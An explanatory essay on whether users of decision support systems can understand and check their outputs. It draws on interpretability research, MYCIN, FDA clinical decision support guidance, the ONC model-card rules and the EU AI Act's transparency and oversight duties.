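# Interpretability of decision support systems and whether users can judge their outputs

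## What does it mean for a decision support system to be interpretable to its users?

A decision support system is software that gives a person advice, a score or an alert to help them make a decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, and banks use them to rate loan applicants. Many laws and codes of ethics assume that the person making the decision can see why the software gave its advice and can reject advice that makes no sense. A system is interpretable to a given user to the degree that the user can understand how it reaches its outputs well enough for the task at hand.

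Researchers have never agreed on a technical definition of interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that machine learning papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and that the definitions in other papers differed. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and often subjective.

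Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients on its wards will need intensive care within a day. It uses a score with three inputs. A patient gets 2 points for being over 75, 3 points for breathing faster than 24 times a minute, and 4 points for a systolic blood pressure below 100:

S = 2 × (over 75) + 3 × (fast breathing) + 4 × (low blood pressure)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the software shows an alert when S reaches 5. An 80-year-old who breathes 28 times a minute and has normal blood pressure scores 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so the nurse sees an alert.

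### Advice and automated decisions

That alert is advice as long as a nurse or doctor decides what happens next. If the hospital connected the score to its bed-booking software, so that 5 points reserved an intensive care bed without human review, the same formula would make an automated decision. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) uses a hiring system as its example of advice, in which the software ranks the applicants and a manager decides whom to interview.

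In decision support, a person decides how to act on the system's output, and an explanation has to reach that person in time to change the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor just names a conference, the student has an answer but cannot combine the advisor's knowledge with her own. A nurse who sees only a red light as an alert has much the same problem. She may know that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, but she cannot tell whether the walk contributed to the alert.

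### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, inputs, training data, method and tested performance. The hospital would be transparent about its score if it published the formula, described the patient records used to set the weights and reported how often the alerts were right.

Interpretability determines whether a nurse can use the facts a hospital discloses about a decision support system. She can add up the points herself if the system has three inputs, but if it has 400, an equally complete disclosure could be useless to her at the bedside.

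An explanation is information offered to a user as the reason for a particular output, such as "5 points: 2 for age, 3 for breathing". This example is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output.

Other writers use these terms differently. Lipton's "transparency" means some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works, which is close to what interpretability means here. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates how an output came about (explanation) from what it means for the user's decision (interpretation). In its example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.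 For the nurse, the explanation is the sum of points and the interpretation might be "get a doctor to this patient within the hour", and she could easily have either one without the other.

"Understanding" is also hard to measure, so Speith and colleagues propose treating it as a set of abilities, grouped as recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. A nurse who understands the score can predict that the alert will disappear if the patient's breathing slows to 20, because the total falls from 5 to 2. A researcher can test this by giving her cases with the output hidden. Asking users whether they understand a system is a weaker test. Speith and colleagues cite the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who had people explain everyday objects and found that people systematically overestimated their own understanding.

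### Where opacity comes from

A decision support system is opaque to its users when they do not understand how it produces its outputs. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) traces opacity to three sources: secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning algorithms.

The hospital could run into all of them. A vendor might keep the weights as a trade secret, and disclosure would solve that problem. Or the vendor might publish the score as computer code that nurses can't read, in which case training or a plain-language version would help. But if the vendor replaced the formula with a neural network that combined thousands of items from the patient's record through millions of learned parameters, even the engineers who built it could not follow a prediction from start to finish. Some laws impose a duty to disclose, which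 addresses secrecy but not the other obstacles.

### Working through a model, or explaining it afterwards

Lipton mainly distinguishes models whose workings a person can understand directly from explanations added to a model afterwards, which he calls post-hoc. He considers direct understanding of the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The hospital score easily meets this definition. Lipton stresses that size matters more here than the type of model, since a very deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree can be huge while the path for any one case stays short. A clinician could then check the path for her own patient without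 reading the whole tree.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The score seems to meet this standard too, though Lipton warns against taking weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A likely reason is that frail people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination stands in for frailty when the model has no better measure of it. Similarly, the hospital's 3 points for fast breathing are the right number only alongside the other two inputs. If the hospital's statisticians dropped blood pressure and refitted the score, the weight on breathing would probably change.

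*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton points out that no such guarantee exists for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee matters a good deal to a developer who has to retrain the model every year, but very little to the nurse.

Post-hoc explanations leave the model as it is. They may take the form of a text, a picture, a set of similar past cases or a simpler model that approximates the original. They let a hospital keep an accurate but opaque model and still give its staff some explanation of the outputs. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the computation that produced the output. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose the actions in a game and another, trained on explanations from human players, generated the text. That text could sound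 sensible without describing how the first model had chosen. Lipton adds that people may be no better in this respect, since the processes by which they decide and explain may be distinct.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, and a local explanation accounts for a single output. The hospital's formula is a global explanation, while "2 for age, 3 for breathing" is a local one. When the formula is a simple sum, the nurse can get the local explanation from the global one by filling in the patient's values. This no longer holds when inputs interact. If fast breathing added 3 points for patients over 75 and 1 point for everyone else, no single number for breathing would be right for every patient, although a local explanation could still give the right number for a particular patient.

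For more complex models, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method that fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near one case and presents its weights as the explanation. Such local explanations may not apply to other cases. Lipton makes this point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output and may look very different after a single pixel changes. A clinician who infers a general rule from ten local explanations may therefore be wrong about the next patient.

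Even an accurate local explanation of a simple score can mislead. The attribution for the 80-year-old makes breathing look more important than age, because breathing contributed 3 points and age contributed 2. But the alert needs 5 points, so removing either input would have cancelled it. Any two of the three conditions add up to at least 5 points and no single condition does, so the system alerts whenever at least two are present, and the differences between the weights don't affect who gets an alert. A nurse could read accurate attributions for months without noticing this, but could quickly see it from the formula.

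### Interpretable to whom, and for what task?

*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, is organised around what to explain, when and to whom. Ward argues that developers mostly need global explanations, because they have to predict where a model will go wrong and correct it, while end-users need local explanations of individual decisions. Accident investigators also need local explanations, to find out why the system produced its output. Ward reasons from each group's tasks and does not report an experiment.

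Developers, nurses and auditors need different information about the hospital score. A developer looking for faults would notice that a 40-year-old who breathes 40 times a minute, with normal blood pressure, gets 3 points and no alert. Local explanations attached to alerts would not reveal this, because this patient triggers no alert. A nurse caring for one patient wants to know what set off the alert and whether it fits what she can see. An auditor who suspects that the score serves one group of patients worse than another needs the outputs and outcomes for thousands of patients. Even a perfect explanation of a single alert would be of little use to the auditor.

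Ward's division is probably too simple for users who are accountable for a long series of decisions. In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, the rejected applicant is interested in one output and the developer is interested in the code. The manager, who is the actual user, needs to know how the system generally uses information about applicants if the company wants to hold her accountable for her choices. The nurse also needs global knowledge, at least of what the score leaves out.

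Clinicians ask for something different again. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. Their needs varied with their role and clinical setting. Some developed their own working expertise by trying systems out in practice. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

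This is close to Broniatowski's "interpretation", and it suggests that a list of feature attributions may not tell many clinicians what they want to know. But sixteen interviews in one country cannot show how common the pattern is. They also record what clinicians want, which may differ from what would help them notice a wrong output. Advice on how to act on an alert, though useful when the alert is right, could do harm when it is wrong.

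### MYCIN and the origins of the demand

The demand that advisory software explain itself dates to the 1970s and MYCIN, a Stanford University program that helped physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. MYCIN applied several hundred if-then rules that its builders had obtained from medical experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the code of the rule in use, and the group realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then developed this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

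*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a session that shows how the commands worked. When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, determining the organism's category, and the rule it is trying to apply. Three conditions of the rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to the goal of identifying the organism, while HOW moves down it. When the physician types HOW for the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. For the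 gram stain, it prints "You said so", because the physician had entered that result.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for decision support systems on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions rated highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25. The physicians also accepted applications that assisted them more readily than those that took over physicians' traditional work. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

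The sample was narrow. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41 per cent who returned a questionnaire sent to Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors nearby. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationwide, but their recommendations say there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. More importantly, the survey measured what physicians would accept, not whether explanations made them better at judging advice. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and the MYCIN retrospective lists persuasion among the reasons for explaining, along with understanding and debugging. The retrospective also gives the weightier reason that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility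 for acting on the advice and so must understand it. But a persuasive explanation will not necessarily help a physician discover that the advice is mistaken.

William Clancey found a different limit when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The program could display the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, for example when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. The order of the program's questions could be just as uninformative, since MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order its builders had typed them. The trace recorded the computation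 accurately but omitted the medical knowledge behind it.

The program's builders could not simply have written down all the reasons for its rules. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, and that a causal explanation can always be given in finer detail, in this case down to the chemistry of bone. How much detail to include depends on what the listener already knows. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he gives such reasons less weight than he once had. He describes them as design rationales written after the fact, which help a later reader see why somebody wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct.

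### Is the explanation true, and is the output right?

When a decision support system gives advice, it is easy to confuse whether the explanation accurately describes the system with whether the advice is right.

The first question is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the system computed. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, contrast this with justification, an argument for accepting a decision that may be unrelated to how the system reached it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation or output looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful or correct. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

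A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output. If a loose sensor records 28 breaths a minute for a patient who is taking 16, "3 points for breathing" accurately describes how the score was calculated, but the alert is false. The explanation is still useful because the nurse can check it by watching the patient's chest and counting breaths. If the weights are wrong, perhaps because the hospital adopted them from a hospital with much younger patients, the explanation is just as faithful but gives her nothing to check.

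A system can also give a correct output with a false explanation. For example, a neural network might correctly warn that a patient will need intensive care, basing the alert mostly on a doctor's order for an urgent blood test, while the screen lists age and breathing as the reasons.

Each question needs its own evidence. A researcher has to compare an explanation with the system's behaviour to find out whether it is faithful. A hospital has to compare the outputs with patients' outcomes to find out whether they are right, preferably including external validation, which means testing the system on data from places or periods not used to build it. Such testing yields rates over many patients, but the nurse has to decide about one. Researchers call her reliance appropriate when she follows right advice and overrides wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice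 is underreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag, such as the 40-year-old with 3 points who is breathing 40 times a minute.

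## What do laws and regulators require users to be shown?

Lawmakers who want people to judge software's advice can require developers to disclose facts about the software, require that users understand it, or require evidence that users notice when its advice is wrong. US and EU rules mostly require disclosure. The EU's AI Act also requires, to some extent, that users understand the software, and US law exempts certain clinical software from medical device regulation if a professional can check the basis of its advice. Neither the US nor the EU routinely requires developers to run trials of whether users catch wrong outputs.

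### The US test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

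1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
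4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. Hospitals may still use it, but the FDA can require the developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. For exempt software, the professional's review replaces the FDA's. A doctor who uses exempt software cannot assume that the FDA has checked its accuracy, so it matters whether she can review it herself.

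The statute concerns the software's intended purpose, and a developer can intend to enable independent review without knowing whether any doctor carries one out. The FDA's guidance is non-binding, so a developer may enable review in ways other than those it recommends.

### What the FDA recommends that clinicians see

To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure:

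1. The purpose of the software, including its intended professional users and patients.
2. The medical information that the software needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. A professional should be able to judge whether the data represent her own patients, and for which groups the performance is untested or highly variable.
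4. Relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything the software does not know, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

A developer can write most of this information once, in the product's labelling. Only the information about the individual patient changes from case to case, and it is the most likely to help a doctor notice that a particular recommendation is wrong.

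The FDA applies the recommendations to all software, however complex and whether or not it is proprietary. Developers can describe the method in fairly general terms, and the agency's examples of methods they might summarise include "AI/ML techniques", expert panels and statistical modelling. A doctor need not be able to work through the calculation herself, so the software does not have to be simulatable in Lipton's sense. A neural network could in principle qualify if its developer disclosed enough about its inputs, its validation and how it handled the patient's case. The FDA also warns against overloading users and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

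The guidance describes several hypothetical products that pass. One applies clinical guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The doctor can see which guidelines it applies, how her patient matches their criteria, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. If the software has matched the patient to the wrong criterion, she has a good chance of noticing.

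Another product suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and average daily steps. It compares the patient with similar people in its database and shows limitations such as days with no step data. A patient who left his step counter at home for a week may look as if his disease is getting worse, and a doctor who sees that data is missing has a reason to ask him about it.

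### A mammography tool that fails the test

Example 31 in the FDA's list of device software is a tool that gives the doctor a list of follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record, including the findings in her latest mammography report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance using later cancer detection rates.

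The FDA classes this tool as a device because the doctor cannot independently review the basis for its recommendations. Other aspects of the tool look acceptable. It uses the report's findings without analysing the image, and it offers options without directing the doctor to one of them. The decision is not urgent, and the FDA assumes that the doctor has the time and training to assess the underlying studies. The labelling describes the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its outputs.

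The developer does not adequately disclose the tool's inputs, so the doctor doesn't know which items it takes from the medical record or the radiologist's report. Suppose the patient's mother and sister both had breast cancer, and the tool lists only routine follow-up. The doctor can't tell whether the tool considered this family history. If it didn't, she should probably consider more imaging. If it did, adding imaging for that reason would count the family history twice.

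The developer also gives too little detail about the data. The FDA wants to know whether the development and validation datasets were independent, and how the cases varied by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors. From a total of 100,000 cases alone, the doctor cannot tell whether 95,000 came from a single hospital, so she cannot assess whether the results would carry over to her own patients.

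Finally, the tool does not show the key variables that influenced its recommendations. If the record wrongly contained another woman's biopsy result and the tool based its advice on it, a list of key variables might reveal the mistake, but a list of follow-up options alone would not.

The developer could fix all of these problems by naming the inputs, breaking down the cases by site and patient group, and showing the main variables next to each recommendation. These disclosures would resolve the FDA's objections even if nobody had measured whether doctors used the new information to reject bad advice. The FDA also does not set out a way to check that the key variables shown actually influenced the output, so a developer could list plausible variables that had little effect on it.

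The agency comes closest to requiring evidence about users when it notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion, but it does not specify what the tests should measure. A developer could ask doctors whether they can find and understand the description of the inputs. A much harder test would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the doctors rejected.

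What counts as the "basis" of a recommendation depends on where the recommendation comes from. The tool in Example 32 ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It identifies its inputs clearly but still fails, because the doctor cannot read the full study reports and the tool does not show which studies best match her patient. It also leaves out considerations such as the drugs' label warnings. The FDA accepts a similar tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs and supplies this information.

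### Urgent alerts

Disclosure does not exempt software that supports a critical, time-sensitive decision. The FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation, however well the developer has described it.

The hospital score that adds up points for age, breathing and blood pressure to predict who will need intensive care within a day would probably count as a device, even though a nurse can do the sum in her head. The FDA's list of devices includes software that uses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm, as well as software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements. Yet a far more complicated model for planning non-urgent care might be exempt.

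The distinction makes sense if the aim is to have someone check the advice, since understanding the formula takes a few seconds but checking the alert may take much longer. The nurse has to go to the patient, count his breaths and perhaps take his blood pressure again. If she has to act before she can do any of this, understanding the score will do little to help her catch a false reading.

The FDA also cites automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the software did not prompt her (an error of omission). The agency argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information.

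Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls this point controversial. It objects that physicians routinely make critical, time-sensitive decisions, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That paper is thin support for a policy on modern clinical software, and experiments with clinicians would be much better evidence. But physicians often decide quickly, and this does not show that they can also check a computer's advice quickly.

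### When the software gives only one recommendation

In January 2026, the FDA changed how it treats software that gives a single answer. According to Cooley, the agency's 2022 guidance said it would consider leaving software unregulated only if the software offered more than one recommendation. The agency regards a specific output as a directive, which goes beyond supporting the doctor's own judgement.

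When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means not enforcing the device requirements. Cooley describes such software as potentially "non-device", but the FDA's wording is narrower, because a specific output or directive still fails the criterion on supporting recommendations.

One of the FDA's examples is software that, like the 1970s program MYCIN, advises physicians on infections. It recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA would not regulate this software unless it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Similarly, the agency would not regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would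 if the tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

There is a reasonable medical case for this change, since adding inferior options to satisfy a regulator doesn't help a patient who needs one particular drug. But the developer often decides that only one option is appropriate and builds that judgement into the software. If the judgement is wrong, the doctor sees one confident recommendation and no alternative that might make her reconsider. The recommended disclosures still matter, because the discretion covers only software that otherwise meets the criteria, including the one on independent review.

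### Model cards under HTI-1

Much decision support runs inside electronic health record systems. A different US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but the National Law Review notes that health care providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare scheme that protects them from payment cuts. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* states that more than 96 per cent of US hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified systems.

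The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers to provide "source attributes" for decision support by the end of that year. ONC later referred to the attributes of predictive tools as "model cards". The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists attributes such as the developer and funding source, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The rule also covered whether a tool used data on demographics, social circumstances or health status. Users had to be able to see a plain-language description on the screen or click through to one.

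ONC wanted clinical users to be able to assess an algorithm's fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness and safety. That is a lot for a nurse to assess, and the card describes the algorithm as a whole rather than the output she is looking at. The card can still reveal errors that an explanation of one output would miss, such as weights derived from data on much younger patients, but it can't reveal that a loose sensor is reporting a false breathing rate.

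HTI-1 was mainly a disclosure rule. It required developers to describe source attributes in plain language, but not to provide evidence that clinicians understood them or made better decisions with them. Clinicians also had to know that the information existed before they could use it. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged them to ask their leadership and their developers to "show me the source attributes!"

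### Why ONC removed them

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop the requirement on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the deadline for developers to comply. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed HTI-5 rule, presents the change as part of a wider deregulation programme that would reduce costs and give developers more time to meet health care providers' needs. The agency proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one on decision support.

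The California Department of Justice (2026) set out ASTP/ONC's reasons for the change in a letter opposing it. ASTP/ONC argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the source attributes, that the expected savings and benefits had not materialised, that the rule did not bind other technology companies working in health care, and that removing the requirement would promote innovation. It also claimed that there was no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified even one source attribute.

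This striking claim describes a lack of published evidence and does not measure use. Model cards had been mandatory for less than a year, and few people would have had reason to publish figures on who opened them. According to the National Law Review, ONC relied for the final rule on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers are well placed to see what people open in their own software, but they also bear the cost of the requirement, so independent usage data would have been more convincing.

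ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December 2026. In the end the agency removed only 14 criteria, but it went ahead with its plan for model cards, dropping the requirements to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them. It also dropped the requirement for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule keeps the decision support criterion in a narrower form.

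TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* describes letters of objection from several organisations representing hospitals and medical practices, which were among more than 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged. The Medical Group Management Association argued that the proposal would make practices assess vendors' AI tools themselves and take on inappropriate risk.

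California's objections drew on an inquiry its attorney general opened in August 2022 into how health care providers use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

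The California Department of Justice also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The coalition's survey drew more than 150 responses, and about 90 per cent of respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This shows that some organisations want the information, though people who rate transparency as important may never read a model card. California argues more convincingly that if providers find the cards hard to use, ONC should consider improving them before giving up on them. The letter also mentions a Texas settlement with a health care AI developer over false claims about its products, and a model card can likewise mislead readers if nobody verifies what the developer writes in it.

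Both sides could be right about different people. A nurse on a busy ward has little use for a description of training data, so ONC's doubts about clinical users seem plausible. A hospital committee choosing between two products might need that description and has time to study it.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, but they may have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC expects developers to spend their savings on innovation rather than lower prices. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether that rule would include new transparency requirements. The FDA's recommendations on inputs, data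 and validation overlap with much of what the model cards contained, so developers who want their software to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to disclose that information.

### Duties to users under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies beyond medicine. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Suppose a company sells a credit score to a bank, where a loan officer uses it to decide on applications. The Act calls the company the *provider* and the bank the *deployer*.

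Article 13 requires the company to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to give the bank clear and comprehensible instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and the measures for human oversight.

The company must describe, only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its outputs and, only "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. Article 13 therefore does not guarantee the loan officer a feature attribution for every score. It also addresses the bank as an organisation, so the instructions could satisfy the bank's risk department without the loan officer ever seeing them.

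Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The company has to design the score so that people can oversee it effectively, and has to put them in a position to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They should be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
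- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes well beyond disclosure. It describes an overseer who can interpret the system's score, so supplying every document is not enough. Its reference to anomalies also comes close to requiring that people can detect errors. But people who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. A loan officer might remember everything from a course on automation bias and still approve a bad loan because the score was high.

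Article 26 requires the bank to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Authority and support matter as much as technical knowledge. If the bank's managers question every override of the score, the loan officer has the formal power to reject the system's advice but a strong reason not to. The Dutch clinicians whom Mingels and Penders studied reported a similar lack of organisational support when outputs were uncertain or wrong.

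The bank could test whether its oversight works by taking 200 past applications with known outcomes, giving 20 of them deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of those scores its loan officers reject. It would also have to count how often they reject correct scores, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not require such a test or set a minimum detection rate. The bank might run one to show that its staff are competent, but it might equally point to their training records.

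Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as many medical devices.

### Rights of the people affected

A loan applicant doesn't use the credit score herself, but the bank's decision affects her. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. It applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

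This explanation comes after the decision, so it cannot help the loan officer decide whether to trust the score. Its purpose is to help the applicant judge whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal. The bank could meet its duty to her by explaining that it refused the loan mainly because of a low score, which reflected her existing debts. She may then be able to object that she has paid them off, even though she has learned very little about how the score works.

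The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a related right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result.

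The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the company could instead show how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant, for example, might learn that she would have received the loan if her recorded income had been €2,400 a month instead of €1,900.

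Companies cannot refuse to give an explanation just because the information is a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believed an explanation would reveal one, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against the customer's. This addresses opacity caused by secrecy. The court also ruled out giving people a bare formula, which took account of their limited technical training, a separate source of opacity in Burrell's account.

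The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still cover some uses of decision support. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore apply when a bank's loan officers nearly always follow the score, even though a person makes the final decision.

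The applicant may find certain errors more easily than the loan officer. If the bank tells her that it recorded an income of €1,900 and she earns €2,500, she knows at once that the input is wrong, while the loan officer would have to ask for her payslips. But if the recorded income is correct, neither of them can tell from this explanation whether €2,400 is a sensible threshold. Someone would have to examine how often borrowers above and below it repaid their loans.

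## When can a user tell that an output is wrong?

A loan officer looking at a credit score and a nurse looking at an alert must both decide whether to follow advice that is usually right. To recognize when it is wrong, they need evidence that the system did not supply, a check that takes less work than solving the problem from scratch, time to do it, and feedback on how past advice turned out.

A user needs evidence from outside the system to tell that an output is wrong, because a user who has only the system's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. For example, a user can discover that an income was recorded wrongly by checking it against a payslip, but not by rereading the record.

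If checking an output takes as long as doing the task, the software saves no time and busy users will skip the check. Counting a patient's breaths takes a minute, while going through his whole record might take half an hour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the factors that affect reliance, and cites earlier studies that found more overreliance on harder tasks. Users may therefore be least likely to check an output when checking it takes the most time and effort.

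Users learn from feedback where a system tends to fail. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a user who knows that a system rarely gives false positives, so she accepts its positive results and examines only the negative ones. This is hard to learn in many jobs. When a bank refuses a loan, the loan officer never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, she may not know whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

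### Sensible advice can be wrong, and odd advice can be right

Without a way to check the advice, a user can only judge whether it makes sense, which mostly means whether it fits what she already believes. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening lines, where the reviewer praises the special effects. The highlighted lines are a credible reason for the classification, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

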